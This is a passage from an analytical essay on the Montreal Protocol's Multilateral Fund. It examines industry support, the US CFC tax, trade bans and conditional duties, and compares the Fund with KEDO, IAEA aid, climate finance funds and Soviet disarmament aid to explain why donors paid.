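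The change in 1986 also came too early to be explained simply by companies waiting for proof. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Benedick (2005) called science the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success, but said that the case against CFCs still rested on unproven theories during the negotiations. DuPont's scientists had run their own models in 1986 and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, which was a good reason to limit growth but not yet proof of damage.

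Science and the threat of regulation best explain why DuPont moved when it did. Commercial interest alone does not explain the timing, because DuPont could have made more money from expensive substitutes in 1981, when it gave up on them, if governments had been willing to restrict CFCs. The political situation changed after the discovery of the ozone hole. DuPont's commercial interests do explain why it preferred a gradual international phase-out.

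Benedick described American industry as "more pragmatic than ideological". In 1987 some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and remove him as chief negotiator. Industry stayed out of their campaign, and Reagan eventually sided with Benedick. The episode suggests that industry sometimes helped mainly by not opposing the treaty. It also shows that officials could resist strong controls even after the main companies had accepted them.

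DuPont had helped to create a market for CFC substitutes, but it could not control which ones governments and customers would accept. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a DuPont substitute, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of the demand for CFCs.

### The CFC tax

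The American government also made money from the phase-out. When a government limits the supply of a chemical, its price rises but the cost of making it stays the same, so producers can earn a windfall on every tonne they are still allowed to sell. Congress took part of that windfall by passing a tax on CFCs in a 1989 budget law. The tax took effect in January 1990.

The tax on the main CFCs began at $1.37 a pound, or about $3 a kilogram, roughly twice their 1987 price. Maxwell and Briscoe count the tax among the measures that hurt DuPont. But it also made CFCs much more expensive for customers, which helped DuPont and its competitors sell substitutes.

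The tax was large compared with the United States' contribution to the Fund. The country owed $13.5 million for 1991, which the tax on about 4,500 tonnes of CFCs would have covered. American companies had used roughly 300,000 tonnes in 1986. If they had paid tax on only a fifth of that, the government would have collected about $180 million, or 13 times its contribution.

This comparison makes it hard to argue that the Fund burdened the federal budget in its first years. But the tax revenue went to the Treasury for general spending, so Congress still had to approve each payment to the Fund, and a later government could stop the payments despite the tax. Revenue was also bound to fall as companies stopped using CFCs, while the Fund continued to need money.

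### The same coalition and HFCs

American companies later supported limits on HFCs for many of the same reasons. In 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act. It requires companies to phase down HFCs in line with the goals of the Kigali Amendment, which the United States had not yet ratified. The Senate approved ratification in 2022, under President Joe Biden.

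Business and environmental groups worked together on ratification, according to E&E News. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that ratification would open foreign markets and give American companies fair access to them. A bipartisan group of senators also argued that American products would have an advantage abroad.

American companies already had national rules on HFCs when the Senate considered the amendment, and ratification then protected their access to foreign markets. Neither benefit depended directly on the government continuing to pay into the Fund.

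The Fund could still increase American companies' sales. Josh Klein, a former Democratic aide on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called it "critical to creating markets in developing countries for U.S. products". DuPont reportedly made almost the same argument to Sununu in 1990. The argument may be weaker now, because China and India produce HFCs themselves, whereas in 1990 only a few companies in rich countries could make the new chemicals. A grant to a factory is therefore less certain to lead to an American sale.

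### The test of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration tested this coalition in 2025, when it asked Congress for a rescission, a law that cancels money Congress has already approved. The request covered $437 million for international organisations and programmes, including money for the Protocol.

Industry did not support the cut. Kevin Fay, who had directed the CFC alliance in 1986, now led its successor, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. He told E&E News that the United States needed to continue its "support for the international process", partly because doing so promoted American technology and jobs. Supporters hoped the treaty's popularity with business would protect it.

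In July, Congress passed a $9 billion rescission package that allowed the White House to take back tens of millions of dollars related to the Protocol, much of it meant for the Fund, according to Schonhardt (2025), in *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*. Four days before the final House vote, House Republicans had published a 2026 spending bill with no money for the Protocol. Davidson (2025), in *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*, reported that the bill would end funding for the whole budget division that paid for the Protocol.

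These measures show that the government intended to cut its support, but not how much it failed to pay. The House bill still needed the Senate's agreement. The rescission law allowed the White House to withdraw money, so the loss to the Fund depended on how much the government had already paid. The law did not change the American share of the parties' agreed budget.

At the 22% cap, the United States could owe at most about $116 million for 2024–2026, its full contribution for the period. If it paid for 2024 and then stopped, it would owe about $77 million by the end of 2026. The smaller budget for 2027–2029 would reduce a full American share to about $26 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

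The administration was prepared to keep the domestic rules that American companies wanted while withdrawing money meant for other countries. Its budget request for EPA continued to support the parts of the Clean Air Act and the AIM Act that carry out American obligations under the Protocol. The United States also stayed in the treaty and argued over the Fund's next budget in July 2026.

This weakens the case that industry support kept the United States paying. Companies benefit from having the same rules as their competitors whether or not their government pays its full share. They may want the Fund to continue, but they would lose less if it shrank than if the rules disappeared. A business lobby that can win a domestic law may therefore be unable or unwilling to put the same effort into defending a foreign aid payment.

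Other donors give another reason to doubt that industry support explains the funding. They have supplied about three quarters of the Fund's money, although many of their chemical companies were slower than DuPont to accept controls. According to Falkner, the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the 1987 negotiations. Benedick recalled finding an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Yet by May 1990 European governments had accepted a new fund, while the United States, whose industry was more supportive, still refused.

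## Trade bans and conditional duties

Donors had a reason to pay that did not depend on their own chemical companies. Without the Fund, large developing countries might have stayed outside the treaty and kept making CFCs, undoing much of what donors were achieving at home. Staying outside was also risky for those countries, because the treaty's members had agreed to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. The leverage each group had over the other explains the 1990 bargain better than it explains the three decades of payments that followed.

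### What Article 4 prohibits

Article 4 of the Protocol contains the trade rules. The 1987 version, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required every party to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The rule on exports was weaker. It barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting the chemicals to countries outside it from 1993. Developed countries could still do so, but these exports would count towards their own consumption limits.

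The parties closed this gap in London. The current text, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required every party to ban exports to non-parties from January 1993. A non-party without its own CFC factories would then have to buy from the few producers still outside the treaty.

Parties must also ban imports of listed products that contain the chemicals. They must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not offer new loans, subsidies or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce them. The negotiators considered a further ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC-113. Experts concluded that this was impractical, and the parties never adopted it.

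A country outside the treaty can keep trading if the parties decide that it is meeting the limits and has reported the data to show it. Membership is separate for each chemical, so a country that has not accepted the controls on HCFCs counts as outside the treaty for HCFCs, even if it has accepted those on CFCs. The Kigali Amendment will extend the bans to HFCs in 2033.

### The choice facing an outsider

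Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the trade ban was the main incentive to join and obey the treaty. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, so their targets may not take the threat seriously. This threat was easier to believe because members had a reason to enforce the ban. Without it, factories in non-member countries could have expanded to supply members that cut their own CFC production, a problem economists call leakage.

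The threat of a trade ban grows as more countries join the agreement. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, compares joining under such a ban to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing CFCs would cost a developing country $40 million, and that its own cuts would save it $10 million in damage from ultraviolet radiation. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so those benefits do not affect its choice. Joining therefore costs it a net $30 million, or $5 million if it receives a $25 million grant. Staying out costs it nothing unless there is a trade ban, in which case it costs $10 million if few countries are members and $50 million if most are.

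| Situation | Stay out ($ million) | Join without a grant | Join with a grant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade ban | 0 | −30 | −5 | Stay out, even if offered a grant |
| Ban, few members | −10 | −30 | −5 | Join only with a grant |
| Ban, most countries are members | −50 | −30 | −5 | Join, even without a grant |

Here the grant changes a country's decision to join only while membership is small. It brings in the early members, who make the trade ban strong enough to bring in the rest. A grant of more than $30 million would be enough without a ban, but the Fund often left firms to pay part of the cost.

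A country in the last row joins without a grant, but ends up $30 million worse off than if nobody had threatened it. Barrett argues that payments made the threat "fair". But rich countries then had to pay for other countries' cuts as well as make their own, and in Barrett's view, getting them to pay became the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Article 4 doesn't help, because a donor that stops paying is still a member.

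According to Barrett, the parties had never had to impose the trade restrictions by 2008. This could mean either that the threat of restrictions worked or that it was not needed.

### Why India and China could hold out

India and China both made CFCs and had large home markets, so losing access to foreign suppliers would have hurt them less than it hurt most developing countries. Their own CFC use was still low but could grow a great deal. Outside the treaty they would have had no limit, and even inside it a developing country could use up to 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person per year during its grace period. India and China had about 2 billion people between them in 1990, so they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year within that limit, about three quarters of the reported world output of the two main CFCs in 1987.

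The 600,000 tonnes is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the CFC production that the Fund later paid the two countries to close was only about a ninth of that. But donors in 1990 could not know how quickly the two countries' industries would grow. An American official cited the danger of losing both countries when the United States dropped its opposition to the Fund.

India was planning to produce and use more CFCs when it first resisted the treaty, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It changed its position in 1992, when it could see its potential export market shrinking and had been promised money if it joined. The general export ban was due to begin a few months later. Either the ban or the money could therefore explain India's decision, and countries had strengthened the ban and promised the money at the same meeting in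 London.

The two countries had the most bargaining power before they joined. As more countries became members, India had fewer places to sell CFCs, so its threat to stay out became more expensive to carry out. After joining, a developing country needed another way to respond if the money did not arrive.

### Duties that depend on payment

The original treaty gave developing countries little protection. In the 1987 text of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the parties promised to "facilitate" aid, loans and access to technology, but the treaty created no fund and provided no remedy if the help did not arrive.

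The London Amendment added both. Paragraph 5 of the current text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, says that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer. Paragraph 6 sets out what a country can do if that help is inadequate:

1. The country takes "all practicable steps" to comply.
2. It tells the Secretariat in writing that it still cannot meet some or all of its obligations because the money or technology has been inadequate.
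3. The Secretariat passes the notice to the other parties at once.
4. The parties consider it at their next meeting and decide what to do.

Until that meeting, the parties cannot use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country. They can vote to extend this protection, but that requires the same double majority as the Fund's budget, so donors could block an extension.

The country is still bound by its obligations after it sends a notice. Paragraph 5 gives it a strong argument for more money or more time, but the parties decide whether to grant either. Even so, donors had agreed in writing that their own failure could at least temporarily excuse noncompliance by the countries they were supposed to help.

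No country appears to have sent such a notice. The threat may have worked, the money may have been adequate, or countries may have preferred to complain in other ways. A small country would have good reason to hesitate, because it would have to accuse the governments that finance its projects. The Executive Committee can also withhold a country's next instalment if that country exceeds a limit.

Developing countries had stronger leverage in the Fund's first years. The London Amendment required the parties to review by 1995 whether the financial help was working, and developing countries' deadlines for the tighter CFC limits agreed in London depended on the review's conclusions. The parties also had until January 1996 to decide which limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide developing countries would have to meet. So donors knew that if they paid poorly, they might not get the cuts they wanted.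 Donors reported their 86% payment rate in August 1995, as the deadlines for the review and the decision approached.

This is better evidence for leverage than the unused notice, because donors made their early payments before developing countries had accepted the later limits. But it does not show what donors would have paid without the review, and the parties agreed on new limits despite the missing 14%.

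### How the parties deal with a breach

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the ordinary procedure for a country that breaks its limits. Another party can start a case by submitting evidence, the Secretariat can raise a problem it finds in a country's data, or the country can report itself. The case goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties elected for two-year terms from different regions. The committee tries to find an "amicable solution" and makes a recommendation, and then all the parties decide what to do. The committee can gather information inside a country only if the country invites it.

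The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives three kinds of response to a country that fails to meet its obligations. The parties can help the country, caution it, or suspend some of its rights, including trade and access to the Fund. A country in the treaty can therefore face a trade ban too. Barrett, citing Benedick's history, writes that the parties implicitly threatened to restrict trade with Russia when it was about to miss its obligations, and that the threat worked.

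Most cases end with a plan for returning to compliance. In 2025, for example, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines explained why it had exceeded its HFC limit and proposed to comply by 2035. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties thought this was too slow and asked for a revised plan once the Executive Committee had approved the country's HFC project. In effect, they recognised that compliance depended on the Fund, even though the country had not given notice under paragraph 6.

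North Korea's case ended differently. By 2020 the Fund had approved $23.6 million to help the country comply, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, but it had used more HCFCs than it was allowed in 2019. North Korea agreed to a plan with new limits and then exceeded them. The figures, in ODP tonnes, come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*:

| Year | Production | Production limit | Consumption | Consumption limit |
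|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.90 | 51.43 | 50.70 |

The excess was trivial in 2021 but very large in 2023. North Korea did not explain it or submit a revised plan, despite repeated requests and cautions from three meetings of the parties. In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other members until it complies, the first such suspension under the Protocol. One delegate called the suspension an escalation to "hard sanctions".

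The ban could have a real effect. North Korea's 2024 figures imply net imports of almost 30 ODP tonnes of HCFCs, nearly 60% of what it used. If other countries enforce the ban, North Korea will have to cut its use sharply, make more HCFCs itself or smuggle them in.

But North Korea was an easy country to punish. It sent nobody to the meeting, and the parties agreed to the suspension without substantial discussion. At the same meeting they were far more cautious about China. Scientists had found that 9,600–13,300 tonnes of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22, were missing from countries' reports for 2023. They estimated that 30–50% of this came from eastern China. One delegation wanted the decision to mention the region, but the final text left it out. The cases differ because North Korea's own data proved the breach, while nobody had identified the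 source of the HFC-23. Still, the suspension is weak evidence that the parties would cut off trade with a major economy.

### Whether self-interest would have been enough

Threats and payments would have mattered little if countries were going to give up CFCs anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using CFC cuts from the late 1980s. In their model, each country chooses the cut that suits it best, given what the others are doing. The model predicts larger cuts from richer countries, which can afford to spend more on protecting the ozone layer. The data fitted this prediction, which suggested that the treaty's first limits required little more than governments would have done without it.

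Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures in the data were estimates used to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The estimation method may also have created the link with income. For example, if a researcher uses national income to estimate a country's missing emissions, the estimated cuts will tend to rise with income whatever the country did.

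Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had to rely on the same estimates. That is a reasonable defence of using the estimates to model what governments believed about one another, but a weaker one for measuring what each country did, since the reported figures are better for that.

Other economists have also challenged the idea that the treaty made no difference. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty did more than record what countries would have done anyway. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, rejected free riding (relying on other countries' efforts) as a motive for not ratifying. That result does not show whether the countries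 that ratified were responding to money, trade or concern about ozone.

The order in which countries joined is further evidence. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) treats each government as deciding in every period whether to join. The treaty grows faster if one country's membership makes joining more attractive to others, and more slowly if it lets others benefit without joining. Article 4 should have made joining more attractive as membership grew, and the rush to join after London is consistent with that. But the benefits of membership also rise over time in Wagner's model, and in reality cheaper substitutes could have raised them. The wave of ratifications alone therefore does not prove that the trade ban worked.

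Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the late 1980s, their result would apply mainly to the easy cuts. Many rich countries could replace CFC sprays cheaply, while India was planning to expand production. A donor's interest in the ozone layer would not be enough to make it pay either, because it would benefit just as much if other donors paid instead.

### Leverage over donors today

Developing countries lose leverage as they complete each phase-out. A factory that has scrapped its CFC equipment can't easily return to using CFCs, and may no longer be able to buy them. Developing countries regain some leverage when a new group of chemicals comes up for control, because donors again need them to accept limits and comply with them.

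HFCs should have had this effect, but the parties agreed on a much smaller budget in 2026. Most developing countries had already ratified the Kigali Amendment, so they could no longer demand money in return for joining. They could still threaten to miss their limits, but this threat was weak in the short term because many of them could meet the first HFC limits without real cuts.

The treaty's enforcement rules also posed little threat to the United States. At the same meeting where the parties cut off North Korea's HCFC trade, they kept the United States on the Executive Committee.

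## The same factors in other treaty promises

Governments have made similar promises that each had some of the Fund's features, such as a purpose-built organisation, an evenly divided board or a small bill, but lacked others. Comparing them helps to show which features mattered, and casts most doubt on shared control as a reason the Fund delivered. The United States kept a large promise to former Soviet states that had no vote over the money, but broke promises to a climate fund whose board gives donors and recipients equal numbers of seats.

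### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. In return, the United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, whose waste is harder to turn into weapons than that from North Korea's own reactors. It also promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was complete.

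The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, more than the United States was willing to pay alone (Aoki 2017, *KEDO*). In 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). South Korea offered 70% of the cost and Japan about $1 billion, which left nearly $400 million without a donor.

KEDO was a careful organisation. It published audited accounts and chose a reactor design that South Korea already used. It also put meters in North Korean power stations to check that they burned the oil for heat and electricity, as North Korea had agreed. The meters often broke down, so KEDO sometimes had to accept North Korea's own figures. North Korea had no seat on the board. The members were the three founders and, from 1997, the European Union, which paid $15 million a year for its seat.

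The oil was often late, but nearly all of it came. Under the agreed schedule, KEDO owed 150,000 tonnes for the first year and 500,000 for each of the next six, a total of 3.15 million by October 2001. It had delivered about 3.10 million by the end of 2001, according to KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002), and shipped the rest by February 2002.

The delays came mainly from a shortage of money. Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, had told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to pay $20–30 million a year for KEDO. But the oil KEDO delivered in 2001 cost about $162 a tonne, or $81 million for a full year's supply. Other countries gave less than American officials had hoped. KEDO borrowed to pay for more than a third of its first $120 million of oil, according to the Arms Control Association.

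The shortage led to a confrontation in 1998. Senator Craig Thomas said at a hearing that, nine months into that delivery year, KEDO had shipped only 152,000 of the 500,000 tonnes (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998). He put KEDO's debt at $47 million, while a State Department official put it at $38 million. North Korea had started maintenance at the plant where it could separate plutonium for weapons, and had warned of serious consequences if the United States did not meet its obligations.

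American payments doubled from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998 and reached $90.5 million in 2002, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, a report for Congress (Manyin and Nikitin 2010). North Korea's leverage probably contributed to this increase. But a warning issued in May 1998 can hardly explain all of it, because KEDO's list of contributions shows that $30 million of that year's money arrived on 1 May. The official at the hearing also said it was unrealistic to expect other countries to fill the gap soon, so the United States had to pay more or let the oil deliveries stop.

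The United States paid KEDO an average of about $50 million a year between 1995 and 2002. Its full share of the Multilateral Fund for 2024–2026 was similar, at $38.5 million a year. But the KEDO payments were much harder to get through Congress, where the Republican majority elected in 1994 was largely hostile to the Agreed Framework. From 1998, Congress required the president to certify progress in talks with North Korea before releasing the money.

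The reactors were much further behind than the oil. The target for completing them was 2003, but KEDO did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Engineers knew how to build this type of reactor, but North Korea's electricity grid could not have handled the power from even one. Upgrading the grid would have cost more than $1 billion, and no KEDO member wanted to pay. North Korea also needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, because major reactor parts relied on American technology.

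Later in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The last oil shipment reached North Korea that November, VOA reported. North Korea then expelled international inspectors and announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006 without finishing either reactor.

KEDO blamed North Korea for failing to meet the conditions for the reactors. Aoki notes that the project had lost momentum after George W. Bush, who was sceptical of the deal, became president in 2001. In either case, the donors stopped because they no longer wanted the deal, rather than because they couldn't find the money.

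The Multilateral Fund was less exposed to this danger because it had many recipients. When scientists traced new CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, donors could demand better monitoring and keep paying other countries. KEDO had only one recipient, so a serious breach by North Korea was enough to end its work.

### Nuclear help from the IAEA

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also offers a benefit in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and under Article IV, countries that can share nuclear technology for peaceful uses commit to doing so. Much of this help comes through the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which provides equipment and training for work such as treating cancer, finding groundwater and controlling insect pests.

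The IAEA collects money for the programme in much the same way as the Multilateral Fund. Its members agree on a yearly target, about €90 million in recent years, and a scale based on the UN's sets each country's share. Contributions are voluntary, as they are in practice for the Multilateral Fund. Members often fell a fifth or more short of the target in the 1990s, but since the mid-2000s they have usually paid around 90% or more. This is close to the 92% that donors paid into the Multilateral Fund for 1991–2003.

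Developing countries have long complained that the programme's money is unpredictable and falls short of their needs. The complaint can be true despite the high payment rate, because members set a target they expect to meet. The IAEA regularly approves projects it cannot yet afford to start.

The programme has achieved this record without requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients on the IAEA's board. Recipients also have little leverage over donors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause like the one in the London Amendment that makes developing countries' ability to comply depend on the promised help. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty but can take part in the programme as members of the IAEA.

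It may have helped that recipients have to contribute too, and that the IAEA considers their payment record when it allocates money. A country that wants projects therefore has a reason to pay its share. But rich countries provide most of the money, and those that receive nothing have no such reason to pay, so this rule can explain only part of the high payment rate.

### The $100 billion climate goal

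Developed countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries with climate change, a goal they missed for years, as King's College London's *COP30* recounts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps the count, put the total at about $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021. It reached $116 billion in 2022, according to the OECD figure reported in Eco-Business' *How far has the dial really moved in climate finance since COP29?*

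The promise, which donors met two years late, was more than 500 times the yearly contributions agreed for the Multilateral Fund in 2024–2026, but the word "mobilise" allowed donors to count private investment and loans as well as grants. Loans made up roughly two-thirds of the public money. A government that lends $10 million can count the full sum, even though the recipient has to pay it back. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, has paid for factory conversions almost entirely with grants.

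The climate finance goal also had no formula for dividing the total among donors. When the total fell short in 2020, nobody could say exactly how much the United States or Japan owed. The Multilateral Fund assigns every donor a share to pay, so the treasurer can publish a list of the countries in arrears.

Donors did better on the promises they made individually. Gabbatiss's analysis for Carbon Brief, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026), found that bilateral public finance in 2024 was broadly in line with the total that governments had pledged. Some countries missed their own targets and others exceeded them.

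The pledges then collapsed. Most expired in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had announced new multi-year pledges. Britain was the only major donor among them. Gabbatiss calculates that public pledges had fallen from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion, two years after governments agreed to a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. Experts blamed wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right. Germany, France and Japan may still announce new pledges, and they can spend money without announcing it in advance, so actual payments may fall less.

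Rich countries were also cutting other aid. It fell by 8.5% in 2024 and by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026). Together the two cuts reduced aid by about 30%, close to the 32% fall in new contributions to the Multilateral Fund between the 2024–2026 budget and the next one.

The figures cover different periods, and their closeness is partly coincidence. Still, they suggest that some of the Fund's recent weakness had little to do with HFCs or its unspent balance. Donors that were cutting aid in general would probably have wanted a smaller ozone budget anyway.

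### An evenly divided board and a small target

Governments created the Green Climate Fund to handle part of this money. Its board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. The board normally decides by consensus, but since 2019 it has been able to vote if consensus fails. A proposal then needs four-fifths of the votes and fails if four members from either group oppose it. Donors therefore have at least as much protection as on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee.

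This did not keep the United States paying. In 2014, President Barack Obama's administration pledged $3 billion of the roughly $10 billion promised by all donors, and it paid $1 billion before Donald Trump took office in 2017. Trump stopped the payments. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged a further $3 billion, but in 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the unpaid $4 billion of the $6 billion the United States had promised in total.

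The Green Climate Fund's board had much the same rules under all three presidents, so the rules cannot explain why American payments stopped and started. The first American pledge, $3 billion, was about 26 times the full American share of the Multilateral Fund for 2024–2026, and its size may have made it a more attractive target for cuts. Most other donors paid what they had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which suggests that American politics mattered more than the design of the board.

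The Adaptation Fund has the opposite combination. It needs much less money, but developing countries hold most of the seats on its board. It helps them cope with the effects of climate change, for example by protecting coasts or water supplies. Governments had pledged it a total of $1.9 billion by June 2026 (Thwaites 2026, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*). It aims to raise $300 million a year but fell short in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

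The shortfall then grew. Governments pledged about $135 million at the UN climate conference in 2025, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. At the next conference, COP31 in Türkiye in November 2026, they pledged only $50.2 million, one-sixth of the target. Spain pledged $27.8 million of that, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31's Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. Germany pledged $11.1 million and four smaller countries pledged the rest. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

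A low price was not enough to make those six countries pay, though any of them could have afforded a contribution. The full $300 million is two and a half times what donors agreed to give the Multilateral Fund each year for 2027–2029, but it is still a small sum for rich countries to share.

However, the countries that pledged nothing broke no promise, because the $300 million is a fundraising target and, as with the $100 billion goal, no formula sets what each government owes. The Multilateral Fund's donors at least agree on their budget before the treasurer asks them for money. The Adaptation Fund is therefore better evidence about why governments make pledges than about why they keep them.

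The Adaptation Fund also has income that does not depend on new decisions by donors. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, it received 2% of the proceeds from certain carbon credits, a share that had raised $222 million. COP31 cleared the way for it to receive 5% from a newer carbon market, according to Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund*. Such a levy protects the fund from a change of government in a donor country, but the fund's income will rise and fall with the market.

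### Dismantling Soviet weapons

One of the most successful promises of the 1990s also lacked shared control. In 1991 Congress agreed to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons, in a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States decided how much to spend and on what. Recipients had to agree to the work and could refuse access to a site, but they had no vote on the budget.

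The programme started slowly because American officials had to negotiate with each new country and find contractors. But by the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent their last Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia. Over two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,000 warheads and destroyed hundreds of missiles, along with bombers and submarines that could have carried them.

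Congress gave the programme roughly $400 million in a typical year, about ten times the American contribution to the Multilateral Fund. Much of the money went to American companies for equipment and services. The sum was also small compared with the defence budget, which paid for most of the work. Even so, Senator John Kerry told a 1998 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that supporters had to work hard to get it.

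The arrangement was weaker at keeping the main recipient involved. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013, saying that it no longer suited the relationship between the two countries, and ended most of the remaining work the next year. Russia had become less willing to accept the donor's control as it grew richer. Giving Russia a vote on how the programme was run might not have changed its mind, though, since relations were deteriorating for other reasons.

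A related deal avoided most of the problems of aid. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons over 20 years, according to *Report on the Effect the Low Enriched Uranium Delivered Under the HEU Agreement* (2005). Russia diluted it into fuel for American power stations and made the last delivery on time in 2013. Most of the payments did not need a yearly vote in Congress because the buyer could sell the fuel to electricity companies.

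### The same chemicals in Eastern Europe

Former communist countries in Europe provide the closest comparison with the Multilateral Fund, because they gave up the same chemicals under the same treaty. Most did not qualify as Article 5 parties, so the Protocol treated them as developed countries. They had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and, on paper, owed money to the Fund. Their economies were in crisis, and several missed the deadline.

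The Global Environment Facility (GEF) paid for much of their phase-out instead. It spent roughly $200 million in fewer than 20 countries, including several former Soviet republics in Central Asia. Russia was by far the largest producer, and a group of governments gave extra money through the World Bank to close its factories, which shut at the end of 2000. Most of the other countries also completed their CFC phase-outs within a few years of the original deadline.

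The phase-out therefore did not require the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee or its secretariat. But the GEF had borrowed the Fund's method of calculating incremental costs, and the World Bank, UNDP and UNEP worked for both. The GEF's voting rule also protects donors and recipients, because a council decision without consensus needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors representing 60% of contributions.

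The United States was behind on its payments to the GEF in the late 1990s while it was paying into the Multilateral Fund. The GEF also worked on climate change and biodiversity, and Republican critics in Congress distrusted its climate work. This is evidence that donors may protect an ozone fund from disputes that damage a broader one. The Multilateral Fund lost some of that protection when the Kigali Amendment gave it a climate task.

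Eastern European countries had reasons besides money to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia faced the threat of trade restrictions, while Poland, Hungary and several of their neighbours wanted to join the European Union, which had its own strict rules on these chemicals. These countries might have completed the phase-out with less help, although probably more slowly.

### The cases against the six factors

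| Case | Careful administration | Shared control | Small sums | Known technology | US support | Recipients' leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund to 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Strong at first | Donors paid most of their shares |
| Oil for North Korea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Contested | Strong | Nearly all arrived, often late, until 2002 |
| Reactors for North Korea | Yes | No | No | Yes, but no suitable grid | Contested | Strong | Neither finished |
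| IAEA technical cooperation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Members now pay around 90% or more |
| $100 billion climate goal | No single body | No | No | Mixed | Contested | Weak | Two years late, largely through loans |
| Green Climate Fund | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed | Contested | Weak | Most donors paid, but not the United States |
| Adaptation Fund | Yes | Recipients hold most seats | Yes | Mixed | Weak | Weak | Far below target |
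| Soviet weapons | Slow at first | No | For a defence budget | Yes | Strong | Strong | Largely delivered |
| Eastern European phase-out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Some | Completed a few years late |

Many of these entries are judgements. For example, "known technology" means something different for a refrigerator factory than for a sea wall, and a payment rate doesn't measure the same thing as a missed fundraising target. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, so nine cases could not separate their effects even if every entry were exact. The cases also aren't independent, because the US Congress voted on most of them. They are mainly useful for ruling out simple claims.

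Shared control looks unnecessary for getting donors to pay, since the United States fully controlled the programme to dismantle Soviet weapons and KEDO's board excluded North Korea. But it may be necessary for getting many recipients to join. Those two bargains had only a few recipients, which could negotiate directly with the donors. More than a hundred developing countries could hardly have negotiated that way in 1990, and they had insisted on a say over the Multilateral Fund before joining the treaty.

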